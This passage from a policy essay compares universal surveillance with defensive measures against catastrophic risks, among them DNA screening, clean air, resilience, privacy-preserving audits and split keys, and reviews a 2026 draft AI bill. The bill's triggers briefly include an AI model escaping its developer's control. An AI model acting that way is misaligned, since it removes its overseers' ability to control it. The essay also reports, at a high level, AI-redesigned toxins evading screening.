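Ćirković also worries that surveillance could create more would-be destroyers. He names this danger after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel isn't evidence, and Ćirković doesn't estimate how common such people are. But the effect would matter a lot if monitoring were harsh and unreliable. If monitoring doubled the number of plotters and stopped 40 per cent of them, there would be 20 per cent more attacks. If it stopped 99 per cent, there would be 98 per cent fewer, even after the doubling. Ćirković offers both ideas as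 additions to Bostrom's, and accepts that an unlucky world might need something like the High-tech Panopticon.

### Building the defence first

Bostrom's differential technological development would slow dangerous research and speed up protective research. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a version that relies less on governments. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls it "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that people should keep advancing technology but concentrate on the kinds that make it easier to defend than to attack.

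This kind of protection is decentralized, unlike a monitoring system. An air filter in a school, or a program that repairs insecure software, protects people without giving officials information about what they do. In the earlier inequality, such protection would reduce p, the chance of devastation, while adding almost nothing to q, the risk of despotism, or to C, the freedom people lose immediately.

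But someone has to pay for this protection. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little of it because much of the benefit goes to people who don't buy it, and that both Bostrom and Buterin leave this problem unsolved. Suppose an air purifier costs a shop $100 a year, saves it $60 a year in sick leave, and prevents $200 a year of illness among customers. The purifier is worth $260 a year to society, but the shop won't buy it unless someone contributes at least $40 a year. Nielsen suggests new financial instruments, or taxes on technologies that harm bystanders.

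Start-ups can fill part of the gap. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin in 2024, the incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for defensive companies after he published his first essay on the idea. These companies will mostly build what customers will pay for, so protection that mainly benefits people other than the buyer will still need public money.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about this approach because defence would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. If there were five kinds and defence had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding against each, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of succeeding against all five. This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone but a much weaker one to building defences, since succeeding against four kinds would still greatly reduce the monitoring needed.

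### Resilience instead of restriction

In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed that governments invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on their work, Narayanan sums up their advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion," where diffusion means the spread of AI through the economy.

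The main alternative is to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this approach depends on a single barrier. For nuclear weapons, the need for enriched uranium is a good barrier. They think AI has no equivalent, because its methods are well known and rivals match the best models within months. If a breakthrough made training much cheaper, the barrier could fail suddenly, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan underrate the barrier to training, which still takes thousands of chips, but they are right about models that people have already downloaded.

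They also argue against restricting access because of the power it would give the state. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license models, restrict open-weight ones, and perhaps limit where researchers could move. The next technology with both good and bad uses would prompt calls for the same kinds of restrictions, so the state would gain more and more control over what people build and publish.

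The American government has tried before to restrict information and software it considered dangerous. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a draft bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The government also limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the encryption rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

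Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. These programs came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. For a time during the transition, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

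Software is probably the easiest case, however, because a company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, whereas a vaccine needs factories and clinics. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for an organization to adopt new tools, so criminals may be using the latest AI while schools and hospitals are still unprotected. They also admit that the American government is bad at the slow, cooperative work that resilience requires. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and it makes more sense to see restriction as a temporary aid to resilience, since a delay of a few months is useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems.

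### Engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic is a hard test for these ideas, because a single release could be enough to start one. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps. They give no figures for how much these steps would reduce the risk.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported a test of the sequence check. They used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that the DNA looked unfamiliar, and screening programs missed many of the results. After updates, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so this is only indirect evidence about pandemics.

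The share of companies that screen orders may matter more than how accurately they screen. If companies with 80 per cent of the market each caught 97 per cent of dangerous orders, they would stop about 78 per cent of plotters who chose a company at random, but none who knew which companies did not screen. A law requiring every supplier to screen would therefore stop more plotters than better software would.

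Air purifiers work after a virus has been released, and nobody has to identify the attacker. Suppose ventilation, settling and natural decay clear the virus from a room's air three times an hour, and purifiers add four more. The amount of virus in the air falls by 57 per cent. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, four-fifths of them through shared indoor air, purifiers in every shared indoor space would reduce that number to about 1.6. Masks that halved the remaining infections would bring it to 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. If each person would otherwise infect 12 others, the same measures would leave the number above 3, and the virus would keep spreading.

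Results in real buildings may be much worse than this. In a randomized trial published in 2025, researchers put germicidal ultraviolet lamps in shared areas of four Australian care homes. The main comparison found no significant difference in respiratory infections, although the total fell by about 12 per cent. People can still infect one another at close range or in rooms without lamps, which may explain the small effect.

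**Early detection.** Laboratories can test sewage for new viruses, which shows what is spreading in a city without showing who has it. If infections double every three days in a city of ten million, finding the virus at 10,000 infections instead of 100,000 gives the authorities ten more days to act. The extra time helps only if they have masks, tests and a plan ready.

The costs below are assumptions, except for Bostrom's illustrative $140. The screening figure is based on a cost of $500 million a year worldwide, and the sewage figure on $2 million a year for a city of a million. The clean air figure is based on a room for 25 people with two purifiers, which cost $200 each, last five years and cost $100 a year each to run. It also assumes that everyone uses four such rooms.

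| Measure | Whom it watches | When it works | Cost per person per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | People who order DNA | Before release | $0.06 | Suppliers that do not screen |
| Sewage testing | Cities, not individuals | Soon after release | $2 | No use without a fast response |
| Clean indoor air | Nobody | While the virus spreads | $45 | Close contact and very contagious viruses |
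| Universal monitoring | Everyone | Before release | $140 | Growing a virus can look like ordinary research |

The first three together would cost about a third as much as universal monitoring, though purifying the air in small homes would add to that. Clean air and sewage testing would also help against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents. Universal monitoring has one advantage over them, which is that it might stop an attack before anyone fell ill, even if the plotter had already got past the DNA checks.

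### Can defence keep pace?

Bostrom recommends disease monitoring and better air filters, but he warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may work only for a while. He is right that targeted defences are limited, because filters would do nothing against easily made nuclear weapons, and cheap machines for making DNA at home could let people avoid suppliers' screening.

Targeted defences still reduce the value of universal monitoring. In the previous example, where narrower measures removed half the danger from individuals, the limit on the added risk of despotism was 1.6 percentage points. If defences removed nine-tenths of the danger, the limit would fall to about 0.3 points. These figures cover only dangers people can already imagine. As Nielsen notes, nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology anyone might ever invent.

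For known dangers, though, people could measure whether defence is keeping up:

- **Screening.** Testers could regularly send disguised orders to DNA companies and publish the share that got through.
- **Speed of response.** It took 326 days to get from the published genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus to the first authorized vaccine that had passed full trials. At a constant doubling time of three days, an epidemic would grow from 100 cases to the whole world's population in about 80 days. Vaccines would have to arrive much faster, or other measures would have to slow the spread.
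- **Repairs.** If open-weight models trail the leaders by four months and hospitals take a year to fix the flaws that those models can find, hospitals are exposed for eight months.
- **Skill.** Researchers could test each year whether beginners with the latest AI can do laboratory work that used to require experts. This would begin to supply the data that Hanson found missing.

If beginners' skills improved faster than screening and response, the case for closer monitoring would grow stronger, starting with people who buy DNA and laboratory equipment. Watching everyone would make sense only if plotters no longer needed to buy anything that suppliers could track and defences were still too weak to contain a release.

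## What would a monitoring system that society can control look like?

If defences fell behind and a government began to watch more people, the public would need a way to judge whether it still controlled the monitoring system. Two questions could help. The first, based on Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor, is whether society is keeping up with the state. The second, based on Pettit's idea of non-domination, is whether officials could interfere with people at will. Five tests follow from these questions.

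1. Can the public see what the system does? People can't respond to a growth in the state's power that they haven't noticed. Published counts help, but after the FBI's uncounted searches it is clear that someone outside the agency also has to look for what the counts leave out.
2. Can the people it watches contest its decisions? Elections are little help to a minority that the majority wants watched, so each person needs a way to object to someone who can overrule the officials.
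3. Can elected bodies cut off its money? The assembly of Brandenburg lost its hold on Frederick William once his own officials collected the taxes, because he no longer had to ask.
4. Can society switch it off and dismantle it? A government that turns off its cameras but leaves them on the walls can turn them on again, so people still live under its power.
5. Does society's own capacity grow along with it? A system could pass the other tests on its first day and fail them ten years later, if the agency improved every year while courts and newspapers did not.

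Society's capacity is the hardest of these to measure. Rough signs would include the number of auditors per officer and how long a complaint takes to resolve.

### Showing officials only what they need

Bostrom hoped that structured transparency could make surveillance both effective and hard to abuse. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea a general theory. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a good example because its handler learns only whether a bag contains explosives. Surveillance video, by contrast, shows the police everyone who was in a certain street, when they may only need to know whether a suspect was there.

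Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts. Suppose a government wants to find anyone who has bought three particular pieces of laboratory equipment from three different suppliers.

- **Input privacy.** The suppliers encrypt their sales records, and computers compare the records without anyone reading them.
- **Output privacy.** Investigators receive the names of customers who bought all three items, and cannot work out from the answer what anyone else bought.
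- **Input verification.** Each supplier signs its records digitally, so investigators know they are genuine.
- **Output verification.** An auditor can confirm that the computers ran the agreed comparison and no other.
- **Flow governance.** Nobody can change the list of items without the consent of several institutions.

If the suppliers had two million customers and 30 of them had bought everything on the list, officials would learn 30 names.

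Privacy-preserving monitoring works best when officials can state exactly what they are looking for. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would rely on software to judge whether a gesture looks suspicious, which is hard to check without seeing the video. Officials could also change what the system looks for, much as a sniffer dog can be trained on new scents. The same computers could find everyone who had bought a banned book just as discreetly. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the tools "morally agnostic".

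Differential privacy, one of the best-developed privacy tools, is of little use against a lone plotter. It adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell much about any one person from the result. A health department can use it to count infections in a city, but police looking for one person need the information it hides.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two small trials of structured transparency that used software from the nonprofit OpenMined. In one, researchers asked whether the video site Dailymotion favoured highly suggestive videos. They wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion approved it and let it run on the real data. The researchers found that the site did not favour such videos.

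In the other trial, Anthropic supplied an AI model and the British government's AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions. The model and the questions went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that issues certificates showing which code it has run. Neither side needed to see the other's input, and the test took under two hours. It was only a rehearsal, because the questions and the model, GPT-2, were already public. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) covers more such tools, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) applies the framework to outside testing of general-purpose AI.

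In these trials the companies could refuse any question, so Beers and Toner want laws that make companies cooperate with important research. A similar law would have to make a monitoring agency cooperate with its auditors, or the agency could refuse the questions they most needed to ask.

### Splitting the keys

Cryptography can force institutions to share control of the data. Suppose the key that opens it is the number 7. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives a court the point (1, 10), parliament's auditor (2, 13) and the agency (3, 16). Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One institution alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Using a curve instead of a line makes it possible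 to require three or more institutions.

The number of holders needed to open the system affects both the risk of capture and the chance that it opens in an emergency. Suppose five institutions hold shares and any three can open the system. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9 per cent. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of responding in an emergency, the chance that at least three do is about 99 per cent. Requiring all five would cut the risk of capture to 1 in 100,000, but the system would fail to open in 41 per cent of emergencies.

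But these institutions might not fail independently. If there were a 5 per cent chance that one party would capture all five at once, no number of shares could bring the risk below 5 per cent. This is the Gilgamesh problem again. The best answer is probably to have different people choose the keyholders. The government could name one, the opposition another and the courts a third.

Anyone who sees the assembled key can keep a copy. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by having each holder calculate with their own share and combine only the results, so that nobody has the whole key. Split keys are still a proposal for a national monitoring system, but they are already in use elsewhere. For example, the managers of the internet's central address directory can use its master key only when at least three of seven outside keyholders take part.

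### Proving that officials followed a rule

An agency can't publish its searches without warning its suspects, but if it keeps them secret, everyone has to trust it. A zero-knowledge proof offers a way to avoid this problem, because it can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The standard illustration of a zero-knowledge proof has two balls that are identical except for their colour, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks someone who sees colours whether they were swapped. That person always answers correctly. If the balls were the same colour, the person could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million tries. The friend becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is which colour.

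A monitoring agency could record every search in an encrypted log and publish a digital fingerprint of the log, which would no longer match if anyone altered the log. The agency could then prove, without revealing whom it had searched for, that every search in the log had a court order dated before the search. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents a similar method for auditing AI software and finds that it suits on-demand audits.

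In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that there is no general method for constructing such proofs when the check depends on an outside judgement or measurement. One of their examples is a laboratory test on a secret molecule. A buyer who wants to repeat the test needs a sample, and the sample gives away the secret. Whether the police had good reason to search someone is also an outside judgement, because it depends on how a judge views the evidence.

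Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem, in which the judge, or whoever makes the judgement, signs each answer digitally. The agency can then prove that every search carries a valid signature. But this requires trusting the signer, because the agency's proofs would be valid even if the judge signed every request without reading it. The proofs also wouldn't cover searches that the agency kept out of the log, so the system must make it impossible to open the data without creating a log entry.

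Zero-knowledge proofs already protect some cryptocurrency payments, but using them to check a large AI system is much harder. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use and places zero-knowledge proofs among those that still need research, which on Ansari's scale means roughly five to ten years.

### Expiry, audit and citizens

Expiry clauses are widely used, and they shift the burden of winning a vote from a law's opponents to its supporters. Repealing a permanent surveillance law in the United States takes both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house if the president vetoes the repeal. If the law has an expiry date, either house can end it by refusing to renew it. Collection under Section 702 continued after the law expired, though, so a stricter clause would end the collection too. Engineers could also make the system's keys expire, so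 that it would shut down every 90 days unless the keyholders renewed them, but this is only an idea so far.

The vote needed for renewal can also rise over time. South Africa's parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but needs 60 per cent for each later extension. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed going up to 80 per cent, but just over a fifth of the members could then end monitoring while the danger was still real.

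Independent audit is also in use, and its weak point is who can appoint and remove the auditors. President Trump dismissed three members of the American privacy board, which left it with too few to act formally. In Britain, by convention, a member of the opposition chairs the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, so at least one powerful person has a reason to examine it closely. A monitoring agency's auditors could work under a similar rule, with a budget that neither the agency nor its minister could change.

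Having citizens watch the monitors is only a proposal, and Bostrom's panels of a hundred citizens would watch other citizens instead. Ten votes would be enough to send a clip to the authorities, which is a dangerously low threshold. If a tenth of the population would vote against anyone who seemed to belong to a certain minority, whatever the person was doing, about 55 per cent of that minority's clips would reach the authorities. Blurring faces wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't hide an accent or a headscarf.

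A low threshold would make more sense if the panels judged the officers. The hundred citizens could view a random sample of officers' decisions with the names removed, and an outside investigator would examine any decision that ten citizens thought unjustified. Panel members prejudiced against a minority could still overlook some abuses, but they could no longer send an innocent person to the police.

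### Should a court have to agree first?

A bill that Anthropic drafted shows how hard it is to set a legal check at the right strength. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. The bill concerns the government's power over AI companies rather than over the public, but it raises the same question of what officials must prove before they act.

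The bill described in The Next Web's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026) would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make this case to a federal court. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

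Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Evaluators could also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, which has standards for evaluators.

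The word "imminent" may be the biggest problem. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of killing ten million people would cause 100,000 deaths on average, which is 2,000 times the draft's threshold. A court could still refuse to block it, because the disaster would probably not happen.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that it goes unused when needed. He promised to revise the draft bill's wording on state laws, which the bill would partly override. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should block first and argue later, because some AI disasters cannot be undone. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a power to block training runs too.

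Whether a court should review a government action before or after it happens depends on which mistake can be reversed. A company can recover from losing two weeks of sales, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. An official could therefore be allowed to block a release immediately, with the block lapsing after 14 days unless a court confirmed it. A court should approve the reading of someone's private messages beforehand, because the loss of privacy can't be undone. A government might still threaten short blocks to punish a company it disliked, which Anthropic has reason to fear after its dispute with the Pentagon. Publishing the reasons for every block would make that harder.

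### Four systems compared

The table applies the tests to four systems, counting the High-tech Panopticon once as running and once as on standby. Under court-ordered account monitoring, the police can read a named person's conversations with an AI company's models if a judge agrees. A registry would record who owns thousands of AI chips and who trains models above a set size, and would let inspectors check. Parts of a registry already exist. Ansari notes that the European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A United States order required reports on models above 10²⁶ until the government revoked it.

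| Test | Panopticon, running | Panopticon, on standby | Account monitoring by court order | Registry of chips and training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public see what it does? | Partly. Everyone knows about the tags, but officials would hide what the software looks for. | Barely. People can inspect plans and drills, but there are no decisions to judge. | Partly. Courts can publish totals, but suspects may learn of an order late or never. | Mostly. The rules and totals can be public, though companies' methods stay secret. |
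| Can those watched contest it? | Weakly. The police or a drone may arrive before any hearing. | Partly. A court could review the law in advance, as Germany's did with Hamburg's police software. | Mostly. A judge decides first, and people can object later if the police must tell them. | Yes. Companies know about inspections and can afford lawyers. |
| Can elected bodies cut off its money? | In law, yes. In practice, police forces would depend on it and voters might fear to stop. | Partly. Most of the money is gone by the time the system is ready. | Partly. Companies, not taxpayers, pay to store the records. | Yes. The inspectors need a budget every year. |
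| Can society switch it off and dismantle it? | Unlikely. Its operators could watch anyone who campaigned to end it. | Partly. It is off, but removing billions of devices would take years. | Mostly. Judges can stop issuing orders, but the records remain unless the law requires deletion. | Yes. The government could close an office and delete a list. |
| Does society's capacity grow with it? | No. People who feel watched read and organize less. | Not by itself. A government could use the calm years to train auditors, but might not. | Not by itself. It needs judges and defence lawyers who understand AI. | Somewhat. The public learns about companies it could not see into before. |

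These are judgements about designs, and many could change with the details. The standby system does better than the running one mainly because nobody has used it yet. Within hours of an emergency it would have all the faults in the first column, so a government that builds it should have to show how it would pass the tests while running.

The reach of account monitoring depends heavily on what a court may order. If a judge could tell a company to scan every user's conversations for certain topics, a single order would cover hundreds of millions of people. Storing conversations is also dangerous because they can be exposed. Chiesa and colleagues cite a case in which the Chinese company DeepSeek left more than a million log entries, including chat histories, open to anyone on the internet.

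The registry does best on the five tests partly because it requires so little, and a system can pass all five and still prevent very little. The registry would not detect someone misusing a downloaded model. It would also miss some gains in capability because, as Ansari points out, developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question.

### Who makes sure the locks hold?

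A ruler could get the data without breaking the encryption by replacing the keyholders, ordering engineers to copy the video before the system encrypts it, or installing new cameras that have no safeguards. In a note, Bostrom accepts that someone could subvert a well-intentioned project during its construction, and that design flaws might appear only after a period of normal use.

Ansari's study supports this worry. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms rest on technology that companies already use, but Ansari rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI system itself, as the operator of a national monitoring system would. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography can help with oversight, because auditors could check a system without seeing the data inside it. This is an improvement, since the auditors would not become a new threat to privacy, but a minister could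 still ignore what they found.

The technical safeguards are still worth having. With them, a minister might have to dismiss three keyholders to misuse the system, rather than quietly phone one official, and the auditors would see that the software had changed. More people could refuse, and the public would have a clear sign that something was wrong while there was still time to act.

Deleting recordings depends less on anyone's courage than encrypting them does, because encryption works only as long as enough keyholders refuse to decrypt, while deleted recordings can't be read even if every later official is corrupt. If the Panopticon deleted everything it had not flagged after 24 hours, a new ruler would inherit one day of most people's lives, rather than the roughly 3,650 days they would inherit if it kept recordings for ten years. Investigators would be unable to search older, unflagged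 recordings after an attack, which is a serious drawback. Neither deletion nor encryption would stop the ruler from recording people from then on.

That part of the protection has to come from society. Suppose a government has a 2 per cent chance each year of trying to take over the system, and the safeguards always expose the attempt. If courts, officials and protesters defeat nine attempts in ten, the risk of a takeover is 1 in 500 a year, or about 18 per cent over a century. To stay within the earlier illustrative limit of 1 in 1,200 a year, they would have to defeat about 24 in 25. If monitoring had made people so cautious they defeated only half, the risk would be 1 in 100 a year with the same encryption.
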